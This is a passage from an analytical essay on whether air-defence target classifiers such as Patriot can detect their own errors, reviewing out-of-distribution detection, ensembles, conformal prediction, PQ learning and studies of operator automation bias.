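None of these experiments tested the largest general-purpose models of late 2026 as target classifiers. Such models are trained on far more varied data, so fewer aircraft would be unfamiliar to them. It remains an open question whether their confidence would fall on the aircraft that are still unfamiliar.

### How closely the benchmarks resemble a military sensor

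The softmax argument applies to any sensor, because it concerns what happens after the network computes its raw scores. The error rates don't carry over as easily to radar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists several effects that a radar classifier must withstand, including speckle, a grainy pattern caused by interfering echoes, and layover, in which the top of a tall object appears displaced towards the radar. A target's radar image can also change a great deal as the target turns. Synthetic cloud over a satellite photograph reproduces none of these effects, though the sensor noise in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment is a little closer.

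Another difference is that an air defence battery works from a track built from many observations, whereas most of the experiments judged each image on its own. Repeated observations could expose an unstable label, as they might have with the Tornado. But if every observation contains the same error, repeated observations could make things worse, because a steady wrong label looks more convincing than a brief one.

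Benchmark corruptions are also random, whereas an enemy chooses jamming and decoys to produce a particular wrong label. But an army knows a good deal about its own side's aircraft and can collect radar data on them in peacetime, so friendly types should be among the best represented in the training data. A friendly aircraft is more likely to be unfamiliar because it is damaged, carries an unusual load, is a new variant, belongs to an ally who joined late, or flies a path that nobody recorded in training.

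Awais and colleagues' method would suit a weapon trial fairly well. Testers could leave each friendly aircraft type out of training in turn, fly it towards the radar in several configurations, and count how often the network classified it as a missile with a score above the firing threshold. That count would reflect the danger on the battlefield much better than accuracy or calibration on familiar aircraft, although it would still cover only the unfamiliar cases that the testers had thought of.

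## Whether a system can detect that it does not know

An abstention rule can use scores other than softmax confidence. Engineers can measure how far an aircraft lies from the training data, compare the answers of several networks, or estimate the chance of an error directly. Some methods have a proven limit on their error rate. These methods are the strongest argument for trying to repair abstention, but every one relies on an assumption about how the new theatre relates to the old data.

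To compare these assumptions, suppose a system labels tracks as "missile" or "jet" from their angle of descent alone. In its training data, every missile came down at 40 degrees or steeper and every jet at 20 degrees or shallower. In a new theatre, the radar picks up a track at 30 degrees, which resembles nothing in the data. It also picks up a friendly jet diving at 50 degrees, which resembles a missile.

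### Distance from the training data

Softmax only compares labels with one another, while a distance score measures how far an object is from the training examples. Engineers usually measure this distance using features, the numbers a network computes just before its raw scores.

For the Mahalanobis distance, they calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of each label $c$. They also calculate a matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The distance $D$ from a new object's features $z$ to the nearest label is then given by

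$$D^2 = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

With one feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations to the nearest class average. Suppose the training missiles average 55 degrees and the jets 10 degrees, both with a standard deviation of 5. The track at 30 degrees is four standard deviations from the jets and five from the missiles, so a threshold of three rejects it. The diving jet is one standard deviation from the average missile, so it passes.

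The method assumes that unfamiliar objects have unusual features, but training does not encourage a network to learn features beyond those that help separate its own classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily.

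To estimate how well any distance score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector would not have the foreign images in advance. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of foreign images. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed.

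Real detectors did even worse, largely because most features are irrelevant to any one kind of foreign object. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the features that helped with one set of foreign images made detection worse on others, so designers would need to know in advance what the foreign objects will look like.

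Designers could also add a "something else" label and train the system on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network correctly gave that label to bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not to hamsters and mice. If an army trained a system this way on every decoy and drone it knows about, the system would probably give the label to similar objects but not to very different ones.

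### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble can reveal uncertainty that a single network's output does not show. Five networks that start from different random weights all learn to label the training data correctly, but they may draw the boundary between missiles and jets in different places. In the example, the boundaries could lie anywhere between 20 and 40 degrees, so the networks would probably disagree about the track at 30 degrees.

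Ensembles can also help distinguish disagreement between networks from uncertainty that every network shares. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for two labels runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (evenly split). The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual networks plus a term that measures their disagreement.

| Probability of a missile from five networks | Average | Total entropy | Average within networks | Disagreement |
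|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 from three, 0.02 from two | 0.596 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 0.596 from all five | 0.596 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.98 from all five | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

*Entropy in bits, for invented predictions.*

The first row is typical of a novel object, for which several answers are consistent with the training data. The second is typical of overlapping classes, where missiles and jets produce the same measurements and the networks have learned this. An abstention rule based on the average would trigger in both cases but not in the third. The ensemble would probably treat the jet diving at 50 degrees like the third row, because all five networks learned from data in which only missiles descend that steeply.

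Training five networks takes a lot of computation. Rabanser developed a version that needs less, because it compares predictions saved at different stages of training one network, and found that it matched or beat the best existing abstention methods.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement depends on how much familiar data the networks were trained on, not on whether an object is foreign. As the training data grow, fewer sets of weights fit them well, so the networks become more alike. With unlimited data they would all agree, even on foreign objects. In an experiment with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training data made disagreement worse at detecting foreign images. However, the experiment varied only a network's final layer, so the result may not hold for networks trained separately from the start.

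### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

A system may correctly label a jet that looks unusual in heavy rain and mislabel a missile-like jet that looks ordinary, so detecting novelty is not the same as detecting error. Low confidence also doesn't reliably indicate novelty. Li and colleagues found that models often had low confidence on familiar images containing several objects, and that confidence-based scores barely separated these from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of about 60%. This overlap matters less for a hold-fire rule than for a novelty detector, because a crew should pause in both cases.

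Heng and Soh therefore try to detect errors rather than novelty. Their ideal score for an input $x$ is the ratio

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c$ describes the inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w$ those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong answers of all rules that reject the same share of right ones.

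Nobody knows the two distributions exactly, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio. They divide the labelled training examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then measure whether a new input is closer to the first group or the second. Their best versions combine this comparison with either the gap between the two highest raw scores or the largest softmax output.

They tested the scores on two image models, CLIP and EVA, using ordinary photographs mixed with sketches, corrupted images and other shifted data. They also tested DistilBERT, a language model, on product reviews. The table gives the shortfall in ranking, where 0 means every wrong answer ranks below every right one, and a random ranking gets about 1.

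| Score | CLIP | EVA | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.569 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| Gap between top two raw scores | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Mahalanobis distance to right answers compared with wrong ones | 0.276 | 0.180 | 0.422 |
| Best combination | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.387 |

*CLIP and EVA figures are averages over several sets of images. DistilBERT figures are for the shifted reviews. The best combination uses the gap between raw scores for CLIP and EVA, and the largest softmax output for DistilBERT.*

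These results are good evidence that softmax confidence can be improved on. For CLIP, the best combination removed more than half of the shortfall. Ordinary distance did worse than softmax on all three models, which supports looking for errors rather than novelty.

The gains may be smaller for a weapon. Most of CLIP's improvement came from using the gap between raw scores, but with only two labels this gap ranks cases in the same order as softmax, so it would add nothing to a system that only separates missiles from jets. The improvement on product reviews was slight. The test sets also mixed familiar and shifted data, so part of the task was to rank difficult new images below easy familiar ones. In a new theatre, most tracks may be shifted, which would leave few familiar ones to rank them against.

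The theory allows for distribution shift, since $p_c$ and $p_w$ can describe right and wrong answers in the new theatre. But they are estimated from old data, so the estimate works only if the new errors resemble the old ones. The example system made no errors on its training data, so there are no wrong answers to compare new cases with. The training data around 50 degrees contains only correctly labelled missiles, so the diving jet would get a high score.

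### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, can turn almost any score into a guarantee. It produces a set of labels, rather than a single label, that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

1. Engineers set aside 999 calibration tracks with known identities that the network has not trained on.
2. They give each track a score for how badly its true label fits, such as one minus the network's confidence in that label.
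3. They sort the scores and use the 950th smallest as a cut-off.
4. For a new track, they list every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new track comes from the same source as the calibration tracks, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 95% chance of falling in the first 950, in which case the set contains the right label. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a bad network produces larger sets. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right label "coverage", but "capture rate" is a clearer name because "coverage" can be mistaken for the share of cases that a system answers.

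A battery could be programmed to fire only when the set contains "missile" and nothing else, and to refer the track to a person otherwise. Fewer than 95% of its shots might then be right, even if 95% of all sets contain the true label. Suppose that, out of 1,000 sets, 50 leave out the true label, as the target permits, and 100 contain only "missile". All 50 errors could be among those 100, and half of the shots would then be at friends.

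The guarantee also requires the calibration tracks and the new track to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. A new theatre can easily break this condition. Suppose engineers calibrate the system in peacetime, when jets approach their bases gently, but jets in the war descend steeply to avoid ground fire. The true label, "jet", will then fit badly much more often. If 30% of the jets score above the old cut-off, their sets will leave out "jet", even though the system's documentation still lists the guarantee as 95%.

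*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for independent cases, the capture rate falls by no more than about twice the total variation distance between the old and new data. That distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.02, a target of 95% still guarantees about 91%. At 0.5 the bound guarantees nothing, although the actual fall may be much smaller. An army can't calculate the bound if it doesn't know how much data from the theatre will differ from the old data.

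Barber and colleagues also propose giving more weight to recent calibration cases. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. This method suits electricity data because the correct value soon becomes known. An air-defence battery would need a steady supply of recent tracks with confirmed identities. Another correction reweights the old cases to match the new setting, but according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it is useful only if engineers can estimate how much the likelihood of each kind of case has changed.

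In experiments on photographs, the loss varies a great deal. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that the capture rate missed its 90% target on nearly all of the alternative test sets. With a smaller network and the simplest method, the rate missed the target even at the mildest level of every type of corruption. Some larger models stayed within a few points of the target up to moderate corruption. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), one method reached its target under shift, but only by listing many more labels. A battery that requires a single label would then refer many more cases, a failure that would at least be visible.

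The failures can also be severe outside image recognition. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined the shift caused by COVID-19. On the tasks where conformal prediction failed worst, the scores had moved by 0.68 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 means complete separation.

Newer work tries to estimate the loss of coverage from unlabelled data in the new setting. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss by how far the scores have moved, and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) also derives bounds on it. Both papers bound the average loss over all possible target coverage levels, however, so a small average doesn't rule out a large loss at the level a battery uses.

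### PQ learning

A system can limit its errors under any shift in its inputs if it has unlabelled data from the new setting and may abstain often enough. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Beyond Perturbations* for a method they call PQ learning. The learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution, $P$, and unlabelled examples from the distribution in use, $Q$. For a battery, the unlabelled examples could be radar recordings from the new theatre, even if nobody knows what the tracks were.

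Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for places where the training data leave the answer open.

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It searches for a rival classifier that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees on many of the new ones.
3. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a small share of the new examples that remain.

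In the example, suppose the first classifier puts the boundary at 30 degrees. If many new tracks lie between 20 and 40 degrees, rivals with boundaries near 21 and 39 degrees will disagree with it about those tracks, so Rejectron abstains there. In the proof, the true rule counts as a possible rival because it agrees with every training label. When the search ends, the classifier can therefore disagree with the true rule on only a small share of the new examples it still accepts.

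The proof assumes that the same input has the same correct label in both settings, that the true rule belongs to the family of rules the learner searches, and that the learner has enough unlabelled examples. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the last assumption is provably necessary. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) develops more PQ learning algorithms, but they still need some relationship between the training labels and the true labels in use.

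Rejecting cases can greatly reduce coverage. The share of new cases that the system rejects is at most its rejection rate on the old data plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. If half the probability has moved, the system may reject about half of the new tracks. If nothing in the new theatre resembles the training data, it may reject everything.

The number of examples is also a problem. With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the errors in the new setting by $2\epsilon$ and the rejections in the old one by $\epsilon$, where

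$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of rules is. A single boundary on the angle of descent has a VC dimension of 1, while neural networks usually have a far higher one. The table shows the error bound for $\delta = 0.05$.

| Examples of each kind | VC dimension 1 | VC dimension 100 |
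|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19% | No guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 22% |

These percentages are shares of all new cases, including those the system rejects. If it rejects nine tracks in ten, a 2% bound still allows 20% of its answers to be wrong. Actual errors may be far below this, but Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some families of rules no algorithm can do much better than the bound.

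They tried a simple version on handwritten letters. After training on eight lower-case letters, they tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, and on a set containing thousands of near-copies of letters the classifier had got wrong. With a suitable threshold, the method achieved low error in both tests while rejecting few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without any unlabelled examples from the new setting, handled the capitals very well, rejecting 46% of the mixture and getting only 0.8% of the rest wrong. But it misclassified all the near-copies. Ordinary abstention can therefore cope with some natural shifts, and unlabelled data help most when the new cases are concentrated among those the classifier gets wrong.

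*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. The learner receives an expert's situations and actions from the training environment, but only the expert's situations from the new one. It then follows a policy and stops when any of a small set of rival policies, all consistent with the training data, would act differently. The number of rivals doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. For a battery, the training data could be recorded exercises, and the new data radar recordings from skilled crews already working in the theatre.

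Goel and colleagues prove that the policy will rarely stop in the training environment and will do nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. Their measure ignores whatever happens after it stops. This makes sense for a car that can pull over safely, but a battery that stops while a real missile is approaching is still in danger.

### When unfamiliar objects can be detected at all

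Detectors that learn only from familiar data face a more basic limit. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) set out conditions for success and failure, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible as it sees more familiar examples, whatever unfamiliar data it later meets within a given range. No algorithm can achieve this if the range includes every possible kind of unfamiliar data.

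A system may be unable to detect that it does not know when familiar and foreign objects produce the same reading. It should accept that reading if the foreign objects are rare and reject it if they are common, but the familiar data contain no information about how common they will be. More training data of the same kind would not provide that information.

Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that for one standard type of neural network, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible readings is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition, but they have so many possible readings that the theorem is not very reassuring in practice. The results are more encouraging for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector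 to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) defines more precisely when detection can succeed. It confirms that a lack of overlap between familiar and foreign data is not enough, even if the algorithm may use as many examples as it needs for each case. But detection becomes learnable if foreign data always lie at least a fixed distance from familiar data, or if the two don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth distribution. These conditions may explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks despite the impossibility proofs. They also suggest that a detector's good results on very different objects are weak evidence that it would recognize a jet that closely resembles a missile as unfamiliar.

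A system cannot reliably screen out unfamiliar inputs by refusing to label those that a generative model rates as improbable. Such a model estimates how likely each input is under the training data, but it can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles.

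Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. The familiar photographs, of animals and vehicles, averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A threshold that rejected unlikely images would have rejected the familiar ones first. The researchers found the same pattern with other kinds of generative model and other pairs of datasets, but it did not always hold when the datasets were swapped. A model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more likely than the house numbers.

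House numbers vary less than the training photographs, which helps explain how they can be very likely under the model without being typical of its data. A biased coin gives a simpler case of the same effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect it came from a different coin.

Better generative models may not help. Li and colleagues found that a more accurate model of the familiar data could be worse at detecting foreign data, and that a modern diffusion model also failed badly. They argue that detection depends on comparing how likely an input is under the foreign data with how likely it is under the familiar data, and a model of the familiar data provides only the second likelihood.

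### A friendly jet inside the missile criteria

The Tornado was shot down because its ordinary descent met Patriot's criteria for a missile. The invented jet diving at 50 degrees presents a trained classifier with a similar problem. The table compares how each method would treat that jet and the novel track at 30 degrees.

| Method | Novel track at 30 degrees | Friendly jet at 50 degrees |
|---|---|---|
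| Distance | Rejected, four standard deviations from the nearest class | Accepted, one standard deviation from the average missile |
| Ensemble | Probably rejected, because the networks disagree | Accepted, because they agree on "missile" |
| Right answers compared with wrong ones | Uncertain, with no similar answers to compare | Accepted, surrounded by correctly labelled missiles |
| Conformal prediction | Uncertain, and outside the guarantee | Probably accepted, with "missile" as the only label |
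| PQ learning | Rejected if the new theatre has enough similar tracks | Accepted, because every rule that fits the training data gives "missile" |

The training data contain many tracks like the jet's, so its measurements are not novel. All of those tracks were missiles, so the measurements do not look ambiguous either, even though jets and missiles can produce the same measurements in the theatre. This overlap also breaks PQ learning's assumption that each input has one correct label, because a real missile could descend at 50 degrees too.

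Ordinary confidence can work well if the training data include the overlap between missiles and jets. Suppose testers fly friendly jets through steep dives until the data contain 100 missiles and 100 jets diving at around 50 degrees. A well-trained network's confidence should drop to about 50% for targets diving at that angle, and a conformal set should list both labels. Either result would stop an automatic shot at the jet. A novelty detector would be no more likely to flag the jet than any other familiar target, because the training data would now include steeply diving jets.

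The system also refers the 100 missiles to the crew. No score based on the angle alone can avoid this, since the missiles and the jets give the same readings. If the testers had recorded only five jets alongside 95 missiles, the network could correctly give each a 95% probability of being a missile, and a threshold of 0.95 would allow the system to fire on the jets. Overlap in the data therefore protects friendly aircraft only if the data include enough of them.

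Unlabelled recordings from the theatre could reveal an overlap that the testers missed. If a radar records 200 steeply descending tracks in a week while other sensors detect only two missile launches, most of those tracks can't be missiles, even though none looks unusual on its own. PQ learning can also reject a suspiciously dense cluster of new cases close to familiar ones, provided it uses a more flexible family of rules than a single boundary. But a newly arrived battery has no such recordings, and an opponent may try to cause confident errors that don't appear in earlier recordings.

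Knowing about the overlap doesn't show which of the 200 tracks are jets. To tell them apart, the battery needs evidence that differs between jets and missiles, such as speed, the way the target reflects radar, or a report from another unit.

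## Why operators accept a wrong label

A battery that can't distinguish a diving jet from a missile by its flight path needs other evidence, which the operator might supply. But to stop a confident error, the operator has to doubt a label that the machine has assigned with high confidence. Automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without the checks the situation calls for, makes this less likely. The value of the human check depends mostly on how many of the machine's wrong labels the operator accepts.

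### The arithmetic of dependent checks

Suppose a machine mislabels 1% of friendly aircraft as missiles, and an operator checks every label before the battery fires. The chance of losing a friend is then

$$P(\text{friend lost}) = P(\text{wrong label}) \times P(\text{operator accepts} \mid \text{wrong label})$$

If the machine labels 1% of friends as hostile and an operator checking independently misses 1% of those wrong labels, the battery loses 0.01 × 0.01, or one friend in 10,000. If the operator instead accepts 90% of the wrong labels, the battery loses 0.01 × 0.9, or nine in 1,000. That is 90 times as many, even though a person checks every shot in both cases.

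Adding a second operator may help very little. If both operators accept 90% of wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, the loss falls from 90 friends in 10,000 to 81. If both read the same screen, the loss may hardly fall. If the first operator accepted only half of the wrong labels, the loss would drop to 50 even without a second operator.

An operator's overall accuracy hides how often they accept wrong labels. In a trial with 1,000 friendly aircraft, the machine would mislabel ten. An operator who accepts nine of those errors and every correct label would identify 99.1% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 99.0% for one who never overrules the machine. To measure how often operators catch wrong labels, testers would have to plant many of them, since a good machine produces too few.

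Deferring to the machine can also be sensible. Suppose a missile label is right 99 times in 100, and the operator's independent judgement is right 95 times in 100. When the two disagree, the machine is right 84% of the time, so an operator who wanted to be right as often as possible would side with it. The only reason to hold fire is the harm a mistake would do. If shooting a friend is 100 times as bad as pausing, Chow's threshold for firing is 0.99, well above the machine's 84%.

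Now suppose that missile labels are right only half the time, which can easily happen where missiles are rare. The operator is then right in 95% of the disagreements and should usually overrule the machine. How much a crew should trust a label therefore depends on how often labels of that kind are wrong. Patriot crews had not learned this in training when they went to Iraq in 2003.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

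In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help with what he saw as operators' "absolute trust in automation". In his email, he described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory's study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project, and Hawley described its results in 2007.

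The team spent most of that summer and autumn reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. Vane did not want another reconstruction of the final minutes. He wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. The team answered with a causal model, which runs roughly as follows:

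1. Designers automated functions without working out what this left for operators to do, or whether people could do it. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation".
2. A series of operational tests showed that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and nobody passed the findings on through operator training or unit procedures.
3. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, its users came to prize "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."
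4. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at both battery and battalion level.
5. Crews then relied on the system's labels more than its record justified.

The second step matters most for the argument about hold-fire rules. Developers knew that track classification was unreliable and assumed that operators would compensate, but according to Hawley nobody tested this assumption. Crews could hardly compensate, because the Army let them go on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. A crew that saw "missile" on the screen had little reason to suspect that it was a jet.

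The project is limited as evidence because it started from two known accidents, so it can't show how often the same conditions led to no accident. The team also did not measure how many wrong labels crews accepted, and Vane's request already contained much of the diagnosis. The diagnosis was not simply hindsight, though, because Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

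Hawley concluded in 2017 that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In the formula, such a crew accepts nearly every wrong label, so losses are about the same as with no crew. This does not describe every crew in 2003, since some held fire on false missile tracks. Those crews had seen such tracks before, which fits Hawley's view that crews have to learn from experience when they can trust the system.

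More training might not be enough, however. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because they are very poor at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise it reliably.

After 2003, the Army accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those in Iraq into its training. Instructors now teach crews to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts a label. But by 2017 the Army had not made training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

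When the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct the faults of 2003, fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks. The test crews had not met their training objectives, so the result doesn't show how much the software was to blame. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

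### Experiments with friendly and enemy aircraft

The Patriot project could describe crews' trust but not quantify it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to quantify trust by testing about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds.

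In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it, and they chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and the results fit. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right.

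A switch does not necessarily show bias, because half of the advice might be right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen. The differences between groups are fairly small. The experiment is better evidence that experience with AI changes how much people rely on it than that most people rely on it too much.

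A follow-up gives a clearer measure of how often people accept wrong advice. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, as they report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

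When the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets switched to its answer, compared with 18.2% of the public. If operators accepted wrong missile labels at these rates, and the machine mislabelled 1% of friends, a battery operated by cadets would lose about eight friends in 10,000, and one operated by members of the public would lose about 18. Both figures are far below the 90 in the pessimistic example, and this difference is the best evidence here that a human check can work.

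A Patriot crew is in a less favourable position, though. The cadets looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A crew in an engagement control station sees a symbol that already has a label, so it has no first impression of its own to defend. The 8.3% also includes only cadets who changed their answers. It leaves out any who had independently made the same mistake as the AI, even though the wrong advice would have reinforced their mistake.

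Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they can't confirm it because the cadets were volunteers from one course, did better in practice than the public (77% against 52%), and took the survey three years later. The cadets also paid more attention to an adviser's credentials. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. This is sensible, but it would make them more vulnerable to a confident error from a system with a good record. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

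### Whether a confidence score helps

Patriot apparently showed its crews no confidence score in 2003. A modern system could show one, in the hope that operators would question doubtful labels. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly the case that matters for a hold-fire rule. In the study, 272 people judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI made eight errors in the 40 main cases, which the researchers picked so that it had low confidence in four of the errors and high confidence in the other four.

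Seeing the confidence score helped people reject low-confidence errors but made them more likely to accept overconfident ones. An abstention rule would already have caught many of the low-confidence errors. The errors that get past such a rule have high scores, and displaying those scores probably makes the errors more convincing.

People can learn to discount a confidence score that is too high. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour of dot in a brief animation. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could rely only on the AI's confidence score and the feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time.

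| AI's confidence | Wrong answers accepted in trials 1–10 | Wrong answers accepted in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48% | 18% |
| Too high | 62% | 19% |
| Reversed, with higher scores for wrong answers | 68% | 35% |

With the overconfident AI, participants also accepted 92% of the right answers by the end, so they had not become suspicious of everything. They succeeded because the scores still ranked right answers (typically about 88%) above wrong ones (about 50%), so they only had to learn to demand a higher score. In the reversed condition, the ranking was misleading, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

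People therefore seem able to correct for bad calibration, but many struggle when high scores go with wrong answers, as can happen with unfamiliar aircraft. They also need feedback, which Li and Steyvers' participants got immediately, 50 times in about nine minutes. A battery may wait days to find out what one track was. An army could provide feedback in training by planting wrong labels, but crews would then learn the error patterns the trainers already knew about.

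Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent people from accepting a wrong label. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts looked at images of blood cells, each with a model's label and an uncertainty score. When the label was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. With so few experts, this is weak evidence, and the 12 responses combine errors that had high uncertainty scores with errors that had low ones.

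The format of the confidence score can matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on decisions made with help from a language model. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more, apparently without helping them detect its errors. Marking it for each relationship the answer described led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. The second effect is more troubling for a battery, because an outside report may be the only evidence that distinguishes a jet from a missile. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a model's reliability but were not enough on their own to improve joint decisions.

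Abstaining may make an AI's remaining answers more persuasive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two decisions, and the researchers told these participants that it would advise only when its input was likely to be useful. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Self-rated experts accepted 53.3% of this advice if their AI had abstained earlier and 38.2% if it had not. Other participants accepted slightly less advice from the abstaining AI, but that difference could easily be chance.

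The AI's advice was always correct and its abstentions were random, so the experts were not responding to better advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention spared the experts some of the effort of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment. The experiment did not test wrong advice, but if acceptance of wrong labels rose in the same proportion, an abstention rule would have to remove about 28% of the machine's errors to keep the number of accepted errors from rising.

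### Ding's explanation from software acquisition

It may be better to start with how armed forces buy software than with operator trust. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces military accidents to these purchasing decisions, often made decades before anyone uses the software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials settle the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design would cost too much.

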